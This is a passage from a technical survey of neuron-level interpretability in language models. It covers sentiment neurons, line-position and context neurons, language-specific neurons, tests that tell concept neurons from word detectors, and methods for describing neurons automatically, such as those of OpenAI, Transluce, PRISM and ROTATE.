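The sentiment neuron seems to recur across training runs. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, though with the opposite sign, as it had in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia. Whether high or low values indicate praise is evidently arbitrary.

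### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

A transformer does not have to hold sentiment in a unit's memory from one token to the next, because attention can retrieve it from earlier positions. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for it in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They gave the models sentences such as "I thought this movie was …" with various positive and negative adjectives and recorded the vector at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones:

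d = mean(x at positive adjectives) − mean(x at negative adjectives)

The dot product of the direction d with the vector at any other token measures that token's sentiment. All five methods found similar directions in GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. The directions had substantial values in many entries of the residual stream, as expected without a privileged basis.

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly and removed the component along it at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. When the researchers removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy still fell by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own,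 so the model must store a summary of the preceding words there.

Individual neurons do contribute to this direction. In GPT-2 small, the output vectors of most neurons have little to do with it, but a few align with it unusually well. Tigges and colleagues give four examples:

- Neuron 1,605 in layer 3 fires on "hesitate" after a negation.
- Neuron 671 in layer 5 fires on negative words after contractions such as "didn't".
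- Neuron 828 in layer 6 seems to fire on "however" and similar expressions after something negative.
- Neuron 1,237 in layer 6 fires strongly on "but" after "not bad".

These neurons may help the model correct the sentiment it first assigns to a word. In "Don't doubt it", the vector at "doubt" starts negative along the sentiment direction and becomes positive in later layers. The same kind of reversal occurred in at least 78% of 27 test sentences, whichever method the researchers used to find the direction.

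The "hesitate" neuron detects a specific phrase, and only its output relates to sentiment in general. GPT-2 thus seems to add up sentiment from many specific sources, and no neuron in the list resembles the LSTM's sentiment neuron. However, the researchers describe the examples as anecdotal, and they mostly studied attention heads. They did not search the MLP layers for a neuron that tracks sentiment across different wordings, so one might still exist.

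### LSTM cells for quotes, line length and indentation

Earlier work on recurrent networks had found units for the structure of a text. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They coloured passages of text by the value of each memory cell and found several cells with recognisable patterns:

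- One is active inside quotation marks.
- One starts each line at a high value, which shrinks with every character until the next line begins.
- One is active inside the parentheses of an "if" statement.
- One is active inside comments and quoted strings.
- One becomes more active as code is indented more deeply.

The LSTM's update rule can produce such patterns quite directly. Suppose that a cell is at 0 until an opening quotation mark sets it to 1. If f stays at 0.999 and nothing is added, the cell is still at 0.79 after 230 characters, which is about the length of a quotation that one of the real cells tracked. With f at 0.99, it would have fallen to 0.10. A lower gate is useful for measuring line length. If a cell starts each line at 1 and f is 0.98, its value is 0.45 after 40 characters and 0.20 after 80. (The gate values are invented, but many gates in the trained networks did stay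 above 0.9 most of the time.)

The quotation is 230 characters long, but during training the model could only learn directly from connections up to 100 characters apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

The coloured passages are good evidence that these cells exist, but they don't show the cells' precision or recall, and the researchers did not silence the cells. The LSTM was better than a model that sees only the previous 20 characters at predicting special characters that depend on distant text. The network as a whole therefore uses long-range structure, but this comparison doesn't show that particular cells are responsible for the advantage.

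### Line position in current models

Measuring the length of a line is harder for a transformer that reads tokens, because tokens vary in length and the model receives each one as a single unit. The model still needs to track line length to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

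The researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of the features track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider for higher counts. For most counts, two features are active at once. The researchers compare the ten features to place cells in the brains of mice, each of which is active when the mouse is in a particular location.

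Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line length differently from Karpathy's line-length cell, which represents the count by a single shrinking number. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average residual-stream vectors for the 150 possible counts lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Removing those dimensions in an early layer greatly harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the vectors for one count with those for another changed where the model broke the line.

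A curve like this makes it easy for a single neuron to respond to a range of counts. A simpler example is a circle of radius 1, with the counts from 1 to 150 spaced 2.4 degrees apart. If a neuron's input vector has length 1 and points at count 45, its dot product with the point for count n is the cosine of the angle between them. With an offset of −0.9, a ReLU neuron fires only when this cosine exceeds 0.9, which happens within about 26 degrees of count 45, at counts from 35 to 55. If the count were stored along a straight line, the dot product could only rise or fall steadily with it, so one ReLU neuron could detect "more than 35" but not "between 35 and 55".

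A 2026 result suggests that single neurons in another model may play the same role as the crosscoder's features, which are not neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight transcoder features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B whose activations each had a clear peak at a certain position in the line. For seven of them, average activation varied with position much as a single neuron's did. In most of these cases, the feature's input and output vectors also closely matched the neuron's, but in one, only the activation pattern matched. Some of the features matched a neuron's negative activations.

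This is not evidence that the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are neurons too. Those features are in the first two layers, while layer 20 of Gemma is past the middle of the network, where transcoder features resemble neurons far more often than in early layers. The neuron may also activate on other text despite the matching averages, because averaging over all text at a given position can hide stray activations.

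A single neuron may detect a range of line positions, such as 35 to 55 characters into the line, but representing the full character count takes a family of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that computing the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku also takes many attention heads, each supplying part of the curve that represents it. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping test on openly available models and finds that size alone does not determine how well they predict line breaks.

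### Context neurons for French, Go and patents

Some properties of a text, such as the language it is written in, hold for nearly every token. In their 2023 study of Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to such properties. They used European Parliament proceedings in different languages, source files in different programming languages, and passages from different parts of the Pile.

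They could have applied their sparse probes to individual tokens, but a neuron that responds to French might not fire on every token of a French sentence. They therefore averaged each neuron's activation over all T tokens of a passage,

ā_j = (a_j,1 + a_j,2 + … + a_j,T) / T

and trained probes to identify the language or source from these averages. The drawback is that very different neurons can have the same average. Suppose a quarter of the tokens in a French passage belong to nouns. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every token has an average of 1, and so does a neuron with an activation of 4 on nouns and 0 elsewhere. To tell such neurons apart, the researchers also recorded the activations of the best candidates token by token.

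The clearest examples include neurons for French, for the programming language Go and for documents from the US Patent Office. Each fires on most tokens in its kind of text and rarely elsewhere. Most of these neurons are in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues had expected to find such neurons because a property that is relevant at nearly every token would be subject to heavy interference if it shared neurons with other properties.

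They also compared each neuron's activation on the same token in different contexts. Neuron 3,108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model fires on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the keyword. The embedding of "return" is the same in every language, so the neuron must respond to information that attention has brought from elsewhere in the file. It may help the model treat the keyword appropriately for Go.

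The neurons don't match their labels exactly. Many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments, even though comments are part of the source file. The French neuron fires on some French names in English text, so it may respond partly to particular words. The researchers think the neurons are each specific to one feature but emphasise how hard this is to prove. Proving it for the French neuron would require deciding what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions, including in text where French would be unexpected.

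To test whether the models depend on these neurons, researchers fixed one neuron at a time at zero on every token. Loss rose on the kind of text the neuron responds to and hardly changed on other text. Zeroing the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the average loss on French passages by 8%, while zeroing one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%.

If the loss starts at 3.0, an 8% increase raises it to 3.24 and lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 21%. A 0.2% increase raises the loss to 3.006 and lowers the probability by 0.6%. The increase in loss is 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons (524,000 against 12,000). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model may have other neurons that make the same contribution.

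### The programming language and the structure of the code

A neuron that responds only to whether code is in Go doesn't track position within the code's structure. For example, the unfinished line "f(g(x" needs two closing parentheses, and once the first is added, it needs only one more. The neuron has the same activation at both points because the language is the same, so it can't help the model predict when to stop closing parentheses.

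The evidence for single neurons that track the programming language is strong in Pythia, where researchers recorded activations by token and measured the effect of silencing the neurons. The clearest single units for code structure are still Karpathy's cells for indentation, comments and "if" statements, but these are in recurrent networks and nobody silenced them. The position neurons in Gemma are evidence that single neurons in a transformer can track line position, but not that they can track nesting depth. A transformer may not need a neuron for depth, because it can use attention to find the bracket that is still open.

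Many of the Pythia code neurons switch off inside comments, so they respond to structure in one respect. But this could also be a finer distinction between kinds of text, because most comments are in English. A better test for structure would use the same token in the same language at different nesting depths. For example, researchers could record a neuron's activation on "return" inside one, two and three nested blocks of Go. The activation should change steadily with depth in a depth neuron and hardly at all in a context neuron.

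### Syntax and semantic neurons

The GPT-2 catalogue contains neurons for grammar and subject matter as well as for single words. In the 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues selected its entries by comparing neuron activations on 100 million tokens across five training runs. For each neuron in one run, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other runs. They averaged these correlations and subtracted the average they got after randomly mixing together the neurons within each other run. The difference exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%.

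Researchers looked for syntax neurons by using spaCy, a language-processing program, to label each word's part of speech, grammatical role and form. They then scored neurons against these labels in the same way as in their tests for single words. Many neurons responded selectively to basic categories such as negation, plurals and particular verb forms. These neurons are spread throughout the network, unlike unigram neurons.

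The category a neuron responds to may match a grammatical one only loosely, as with two Pythia 6.9B neurons from the 2023 study. Neuron 8,915 in layer 8, found with a probe for passive verbs, fires on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify a noun, like "sent" in "the letter sent yesterday". Neuron 7,566 in layer 9, found with a probe for verbs in general, fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Labelling these neurons "passive verb" and "verb" in a catalogue would hide the mismatches.

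In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons' output vectors raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, particularly sentence openings such as "However" and "Finally", and lower those of most lowercase tokens. The lowercase tokens they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which often follow a full stop in a web address.

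Semantic neurons respond to a topic, a place or a kind of text. In GPT-2 medium, one neuron fires most strongly on places in Canada, another on places in Japan and a third on places in Latin America. A fourth fires in medical text, such as the abstracts of research papers, and many fire on any text that is not in English. These non-English neurons respond to more languages than the French neuron does, so a neuron can be active throughout a French passage without being specific to French.

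These features are harder to find automatically, because spaCy has no label for "a place in Canada". Gurnee and colleagues instead labelled each passage by the part of the Pile it came from and by topics, which they extracted with a statistical method and named by hand. They acknowledge that this leaves many interpretable neurons without a category. The catalogue also covers only neurons that recur across training runs, so it can't show how common syntax and semantic neurons are among the other 98.7%.

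### Language-specific neurons in newer models

More recent work on languages covers newer models but uses a different definition of a neuron. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, examined 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention layers. A neuron N is related to a language if setting its weights to zero changes the model's output vector by at least some threshold s on every sentence x in a sample of that language:

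‖output(x) − output without N(x)‖ ≥ s

The researchers used 1,000 sentences per language. They call a neuron shared if it meets this condition in all six languages, and exclusive to a language if it meets the condition in that language but not in all six. The shared set and each language's exclusive set typically contain about 0.3% of a model's neurons.

The name "exclusive" is misleading because the rule excludes only neurons shared by all six languages. A neuron that matters for French, German and English but not for Thai would appear in the exclusive sets of all three European languages. The rule also does not depend on when a neuron fires. The French neuron in Pythia qualifies as a context neuron because of its activations, even in the large model where silencing it has almost no effect. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, it might not qualify as a French neuron.

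Deactivating either the shared set or an exclusive set severely damaged the models' predictions, while deactivating the same number of random neurons hardly changed them. This shows that a small part of a model can be essential, but it is weak evidence of specialisation. The researchers had chosen the neurons because removing them changes the output, so removing them should do more damage than removing random ones. A better test would deactivate the French set and measure the loss in both French and Thai. If the neurons are specific to French, only the French predictions should get much worse.

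The study also found that the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rises from one generation of a model family to the next. The increase closely follows improvements on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92 among models of similar size from the same family. In later generations, removing a shared neuron also tends to do more damage relative to removing an exclusive one. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared neurons support abstract thought independent of language.

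A row of weights that matters for every sentence in six languages might simply control the size of the residual stream or the confidence of predictions, as entropy neurons do, rather than represent meaning. To link the shared neurons to meaning, researchers could check whether the neurons activate similarly for a sentence and its translation but differently for unrelated sentences.

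## Telling a concept from a list of words

Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B whose automatically written description begins with the words "largest", "biggest" and "size". The neuron may respond to those words, or it may respond to size however a text expresses it. Both readings fit the examples behind the description, so telling them apart requires new text that expresses size without using those words, such as "the sofa barely fit through the door". A neuron for size should fire on that text, but a detector of those words should not.

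### Tests for abstraction

The simplest way to tell whether a neuron detects a concept or a list of words is to test it on wordings that weren't used to describe it. Suppose researchers collect 50 expressions of size, describe the neuron based on its activations on 25 of them, and then record its activations on the other 25. If it fires on 20 of the first group and 18 of the second, the description also fits new wordings. If it fires on 20 of the first group but only 2 of the second, it probably detects a list of words. A longer list could always explain the first result too, but it would have to grow with every new batch of expressions, while the concept would stay the same.

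The table applies this test and four others to a hypothetical neuron for praise.

| Test | Example | Detector of "good", "great" and similar words | Neuron for praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | "I couldn't put this book down" | Silent | Fires |
| Another language | "Je l'ai lu d'une traite" (French for "I read it in one sitting") | Silent | Fires |
| Negation | "The food was not good" | Fires | Silent |
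| Second meaning | "The shop has closed for good" | Fires | Silent |
| Same word in different contexts | "Unpredictable", of a film's plot and of a car's steering | Same activation for both | Fires only for the plot |

A direct translation is a weak test for a concept neuron, because a neuron could have one trigger word in each language and still be a word detector. The French sentence in the table is a stronger test because it contains no word for "good".

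For the last three tests, the context has to come before the word. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "The food was good, said nobody", a neuron's activation at "good" can't depend on "said nobody". A neuron in an early layer might also fail the negation test because the model has not yet combined the negation with the word it negates, as in GPT-2 small with "Don't doubt it".

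How a neuron should respond to negation also depends on which concept it supposedly tracks. A neuron for praise should not fire at "not good", but a neuron for the topic of weather should fire at both "cold" and "not cold".

High accuracy on labelled text is weaker evidence of a concept than any of these tests. The sentiment neuron classified film reviews well, but counting favourable and unfavourable words also classifies many of them correctly.

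### Pronouns and sport

One of the word detectors that Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found in OPT-66B fires on forms of "he", "him" and "himself". The words' shared meaning might suggest that the neuron detects a concept, such as male people or masculine pronouns.

Under the detection rule's 95% thresholds, the neuron fires on the listed tokens almost regardless of the preceding text, and at most 5% of its firings fall on other tokens. If "his", which is not on the list, occurs half as often as the listed words combined, the neuron can fire on at most about 11% of the occurrences of "his". The same 5% also has to include any firings on "man", "king", "John" and every other way of referring to a male person.

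The neuron could still be detecting a narrower concept, masculine pronouns other than possessives. Standard English has only three of these, "he", "him" and "himself", so there is no other English word to test whether the neuron responds to the concept or only to the list. Pronouns in other languages, such as Spanish "él", could test this if OPT has learned enough of the language. The published counts come from mostly English text, so they don't settle the question.

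Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia that seemed to respond to athletes but actually responded to sport in general. This mistake is easy to make with a probe, because passages about athletes mention matches, teams and leagues far more often than passages about singers or politicians do. A neuron that responds to sport can therefore separate athletes from other people very well.

The five tests in the table might not expose the error, because a sport neuron also fires on new wordings and in other languages. Exposing it requires examples that separate the two properties. An athlete neuron should fire on text about a sprinter filing a tax return but not on text about a prime minister watching a football match, while a sport neuron should do the opposite.

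### Size and cold in nine languages

The neuron described as "largest", "biggest" and "size" has passed a version of the language test. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 54 prompts, which asked for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic. For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens. They used AUC to measure how well a neuron's contributions separated the 18 prompts about size from the other 36.

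The size neuron scored 1.000. It contributed more to every size prompt, in all nine languages, than to any prompt about speed or temperature. The English words in its description therefore cover only part of what it does.

The same is true of some neurons for speed. One in layer 16, whose description begins with "Fast", scored 0.972. Its average contribution to the 36 other prompts was 0.00%, so we would expect this score if it contributed to 17 of the 18 speed prompts. (The remaining speed prompt ties with the 36 others and counts as half, which gives 17.5/18.) Another neuron, in layer 25, has a description about "más" and "più", the Spanish and Italian words for "more". By the same calculation, it contributed to 14 of the 18 speed prompts, so it must have contributed in at least seven languages.

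The first of two gaps in this evidence is that a contribution depends on both the neuron's activation and its effect on the likeliest next tokens. A neuron could be equally active on all 54 prompts and still score 1.000 if its output vector affected only words for size, because those words are likely answers only to the size prompts. Such a neuron would promote size words in nine languages, which is also interesting but describes only its output. Recording the neuron's activations on the same prompts would settle whether it is more active on the size prompts.

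The second gap is that the experiment uses only two size words per language, so a detector with a list of 18 words would do equally well. The experiment does not include sentences like the one about the sofa, negated phrases or words with a second meaning.

Arora and colleagues give a neuron in layer 2 as an example of a multilingual concept neuron, but it is especially plausible that this one detects only a list of translations. Its description mentions the German words "kalter" and "kaltes" and the Spanish "fria", all meaning "cold", in connection with cold conditions or weather. Layer 2 is near the start of a 32-layer network, where models are still assembling words from their pieces, and a neuron there could detect several spellings without representing temperature.

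The German term for the Cold War, "Kalter Krieg", is a convenient test for this neuron because it also appears with a lower-case "kalter", the exact word in the description. A word detector should fire on "kalter Krieg" but not on "Bring a coat, the lake has frozen over". A neuron for low temperature should do the opposite.

### Apology and distress in Gemma

Shabalin and Piotrowski searched Gemma 3 27B for neurons involved in distress, their term for strong negative emotional states. Earlier researchers had elicited it by giving the model impossible arithmetic puzzles over three turns and firmly rejecting its answers. Shabalin and Piotrowski condensed this into a single prompt and added a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes the residual stream towards a chosen state. They traced the vector's influence to individual neurons in later layers. Claude Haiku then selected the neurons that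 seemed to correspond to apology or distress.

This selection shows that the steering vector influences the neurons, but not what an "apology" neuron detects. If all of a neuron's top examples contain "apologize", "apology" or "apologies", a language model would reasonably label it an apology neuron whether the neuron responds to those words or to expressions of regret in general.

Several test sentences would help show whether a neuron responds to the word, to apologies or to distress. "That was my fault, please forgive me" apologizes without using the word, while "She never apologized" uses it to report that no apology was made. The title of Plato's *Apology* uses the word in another sense, since the work is a speech in Socrates' defence. A shop's notice apologizing for any inconvenience is a real but calm apology, so a neuron that fires on it can't be specific to distress. These distinctions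 affect how one interprets the circuit, because a neuron that fires because the model is about to write "I apologize" reflects the wording of the reply, which the model may have learned as routine politeness.

### Describing every neuron automatically

Composing such tests takes time, and even a small model has tens of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for describing neurons automatically and applied it to all 307,200 in GPT-2 XL. It has three steps:

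1. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which the neuron is highly active, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A second copy of the model, the simulator, receives the explanation and other excerpts without their activations. It predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron score about 0.

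Suppose that a neuron's activations on the five words of "The grim weather brought snow" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. Given the explanation "the word 'weather'", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, for a correlation score of 0.75. Given "weather and its forms", it predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 8, for a score of 0.98. The narrow explanation still scores fairly well even though it misses one of the neuron's two triggers. If none of the test excerpts mentioned snow, the two explanations would score equally well.

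Most of the GPT-2 XL explanations predict poorly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that only about 1,000 neurons, or one in 307, have a score of at least 0.8. The neurons whose explanations failed Huang and colleagues' tests came from this high-scoring group.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research laboratory Transluce, extended the approach to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Llama descriptions above come from its catalogue, which describes the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 MLP neurons separately, for a total of 917,504 descriptions. One neuron, for example, is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on the word "east" or "eastern".

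They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For each sign, they gave a language model 10 to 20 of the most activating excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and had it write 25 candidate descriptions. They then scored every candidate with a version of Llama 3.1 8B they had trained as a simulator, and kept the best. The catalogue cost about $21,000, or under five cents per neuron.

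A neuron in the model's last layer shows why it helps to write many candidate explanations. Its top excerpts include "WILL BE ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and a Russian word containing "наб" ("nab"). One explanation, that the neuron responds to stability and reliability, scored 0.08. Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The neuron fires in three languages and two alphabets, but its triggers share a spelling or a sound, so activity in several languages is not enough to show that a neuron responds to meaning.

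On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61. Descriptions by a human expert, one of the authors, averaged 0.55, even though the expert could see the simulator's scores and revise the descriptions. But the simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, so it may have scored their style higher. When Choi and colleagues used an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator instead, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. This narrowed the gap between them and showed that a large part of the 0.61 depended on the simulator.

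For comparison, the reported average score of the GPT-2 XL explanations is 0.151. The two catalogues differ in the model described, the text and the simulator, so Llama's higher average does not show that its neurons are easier to understand.

### Why top examples mislead

Descriptions in both catalogues are based on the excerpts that activate a neuron most. A neuron may fire on a million excerpts in a large collection of text, so the top 20 would be only 0.002% of them. This is how the Pythia neuron that fires on "prime factors" could be mistaken for a detector of a German word fragment.

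The scores in the Transluce catalogue do little to expose such errors, because 20 of the 25 excerpts used for scoring are also top examples and only five are random. If a neuron has a second trigger that occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the five random excerpts have a 0.5% chance of including it, so the description can omit this trigger and keep its high score. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions don't represent a neuron's full behaviour, and report "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

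The choice of dataset causes a related error, which Bolukbasi and colleagues named in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They found that a neuron's most activating sentences can suggest one simple concept in one dataset and something different in another. Each dataset covers only a narrow part of what people write, so its most activating sentences tend to resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the neuron.

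A neuron might respond to anything arranged in order of time. Its top examples would all be cooking steps in a collection of recipes and careers in a collection of biographies, and each set would seem to be clear evidence for a concept that is wrong. Running the neuron on a different collection would help reveal the mistake, but checking the description on more text from the same collection would not, because the new examples would have the same bias.

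A neuron's top examples can also look like a list of surface patterns when the neuron has an abstract role. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contributions depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for each digit, with an AUC of at least 0.9 (or at most 0.1, for neurons that contribute less when the answer has that digit). The last digit is the remainder after division by 10, so as a check they repeated the search with other divisors. Remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, which have no role in decimal addition, gave AUCs between 0.4 and 0.6.

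The last digit of a sum is a good test of abstraction because no single number in the problem determines it. The answers to 3 + 4 and 58 + 69 both end in 7, but the two problems share no digits. The Transluce descriptions of neurons that separate sums by their last digit mostly mention numbers or dates in general. One neuron separates sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999, but its description is about the word "and" before lists.

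The best of these descriptions belongs to a neuron for sums that end in 7. The description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. The marked tokens in these years are "201" and "179", which come just before the 7, so the neuron may promote a final 7 in both settings. One could easily miss this by reading the examples as a list of years. As with the size neuron, these scores measure contributions, so part of the selectivity may come from the neuron's output.

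### Several descriptions for one neuron

One response to these problems is to sample more of the neuron's activations and allow more than one description. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 excerpts per neuron, spread evenly over the top 1% of activations. A second model converted each excerpt to a vector representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm divided the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then described each group.

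The descriptions of one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an" before certain nouns, although the OpenAI catalogue had marked the neuron as possibly responding to a single concept. Another neuron received almost the same description, units of time, for every group, which suggests that it does respond to one concept.

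To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write new text that fits it and measured how well the neuron's activation separated this text from control text. The table gives the average AUC.

| Description | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's single description | 0.64 | – |

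Comparing 0.85 with 0.64 overstates PRISM's advantage, because the best of five descriptions will usually beat a single one even if all are equally good. As a control, the researchers gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions written for other neurons, and the best of the five still averaged 0.65. PRISM's best descriptions therefore score well above what selection alone would produce, but its typical description is about as accurate as OpenAI's. On Llama, the typical description is barely better than guessing.

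The method also ranks excerpts by average activation over 512 tokens, which suits a context neuron that fires throughout a passage. But a word detector that fires strongly on only one of those tokens has a low average even on its best excerpt, so an excerpt with many weak, unrelated firings could rank higher.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of descriptions per neuron vary. One language model writes a broad account of the neuron's top examples, another splits it into separate conditions, and a clustering step groups conditions with similar meanings. Another model then revises each description over about five rounds, using the description's score as feedback. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

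Revision raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, the average rose from 0.453 to 0.508. These numbers are not comparable with Transluce's 0.61, because NeuronScope is designed to match each description to its own part of the neuron's activations.

The number of concepts depends on how the method separates them. A clustering step might count examples about "large" and examples about "tiny" as two concepts, where a person would see one, size. It might also group sentences because they have a similar subject, when the neuron fires on a comma in each. Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope solves the problem of telling a concept from a list of words, because the description of each group can still be either.

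### Descriptions from outputs and weights

A description can also start from how a neuron changes the model's predictions. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a unit whose top inputs concern bidding and competition, and that promotes the word "war" and its translations. Neither the inputs nor the promoted words explain the unit alone, but together they suggest that it predicts "war" in phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war".

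The study compared three sources of descriptions for 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first was the text examples that activated the neuron most. The second was the list of tokens that its output vector promotes or suppresses most. For the third, the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at a high value on 32 short prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

They tested each description against the neuron's inputs and outputs. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five, so an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. In the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron while the model under study wrote one set of text, then amplified random neurons while it wrote two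 more. Gemini had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Source of the description | Input test passed | Output test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Top examples, Transluce's descriptions | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Tokens that the output vector affects | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Tokens that change when the neuron is amplified | 74.0% | 43.8% |
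| All three, joined into one description | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Descriptions based on the examples that activate a neuron most predict its inputs well, but predict its effects only slightly better than chance. Output-based descriptions predict effects better but still fail more than half the time. Combining all three methods gives reasonable results on both tests.

The input test comes close to the test of new wording, since Gemini writes sentences that the describing model has never seen. But given a description like "the tokens 'largest' and 'biggest'", Gemini will write sentences that contain those words, and a word detector will pass. The test would be much more informative if Gemini had to avoid the words in the description and their direct translations. A neuron for size should still pass, but a detector of the listed words should do no better than chance.

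Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate a neuron's triggers without collecting activations at all. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, and looks for a nearby vector v that lines up with a small set of tokens. It does this by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

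The first term favours vectors with extreme scores for only a few tokens, like the output vectors of prediction neurons. The second keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. After finding a vector, the method masks the tokens with extreme scores and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

To check that a channel accounts for part of what makes a neuron fire, the researchers removed v's direction from w and reran the neuron on its top examples. The activation fell almost to zero on examples that matched the channel and hardly changed on the rest. The channels therefore correspond to triggers that one can switch off separately. However, the researchers chose which examples matched a channel by how well the examples lined up with it, which makes a difference of this kind likely.

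A language model judge also had to pick which of five channel descriptions matched the neurons' activating texts. It was correct 49% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 20% for guessing. When the same test used units from sparse autoencoders, the judge was correct 36% to 49% of the time.

Avrahamy and colleagues then combined the channel descriptions into one description per neuron and compared it with Transluce's for 150 neurons in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A judge saw a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. A description based on the top 20 examples is likely to miss these less extreme activations. Finding the channels requires no text, but the researchers used both tokens and activating examples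 to write the channel descriptions.

Because kurtosis favors vectors that align with a few tokens, every channel starts out as a list of words. A channel for size might contain "largest", "groß" and "grande", but the list alone would not show whether the neuron also fires on text that implies size without using a size word, such as "the sofa barely fits through the door". A property without a characteristic vocabulary, such as a token's position in its line, may produce no channel.

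## Which features get a neuron of their own

In Pythia, "social security" apparently shares its neurons with many other phrases, while French seems to have a neuron to itself. In the 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues explain the difference by working out when features can share neurons with little interference. *Neurons in Large Language Models*, from the same year, proposes nearly the opposite explanation, that words and other surface patterns get dedicated neurons because there are few of them, while semantic concepts are too numerous for this.

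### The argument for sharing

Gurnee and colleagues start from the premise that a model needs more features than it has neurons, and give people's names as an example. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably has information about more people than that. Most full names span several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues argue that adding up the tokens' embeddings could not distinguish all these people, so some neurons must respond to combinations of tokens.

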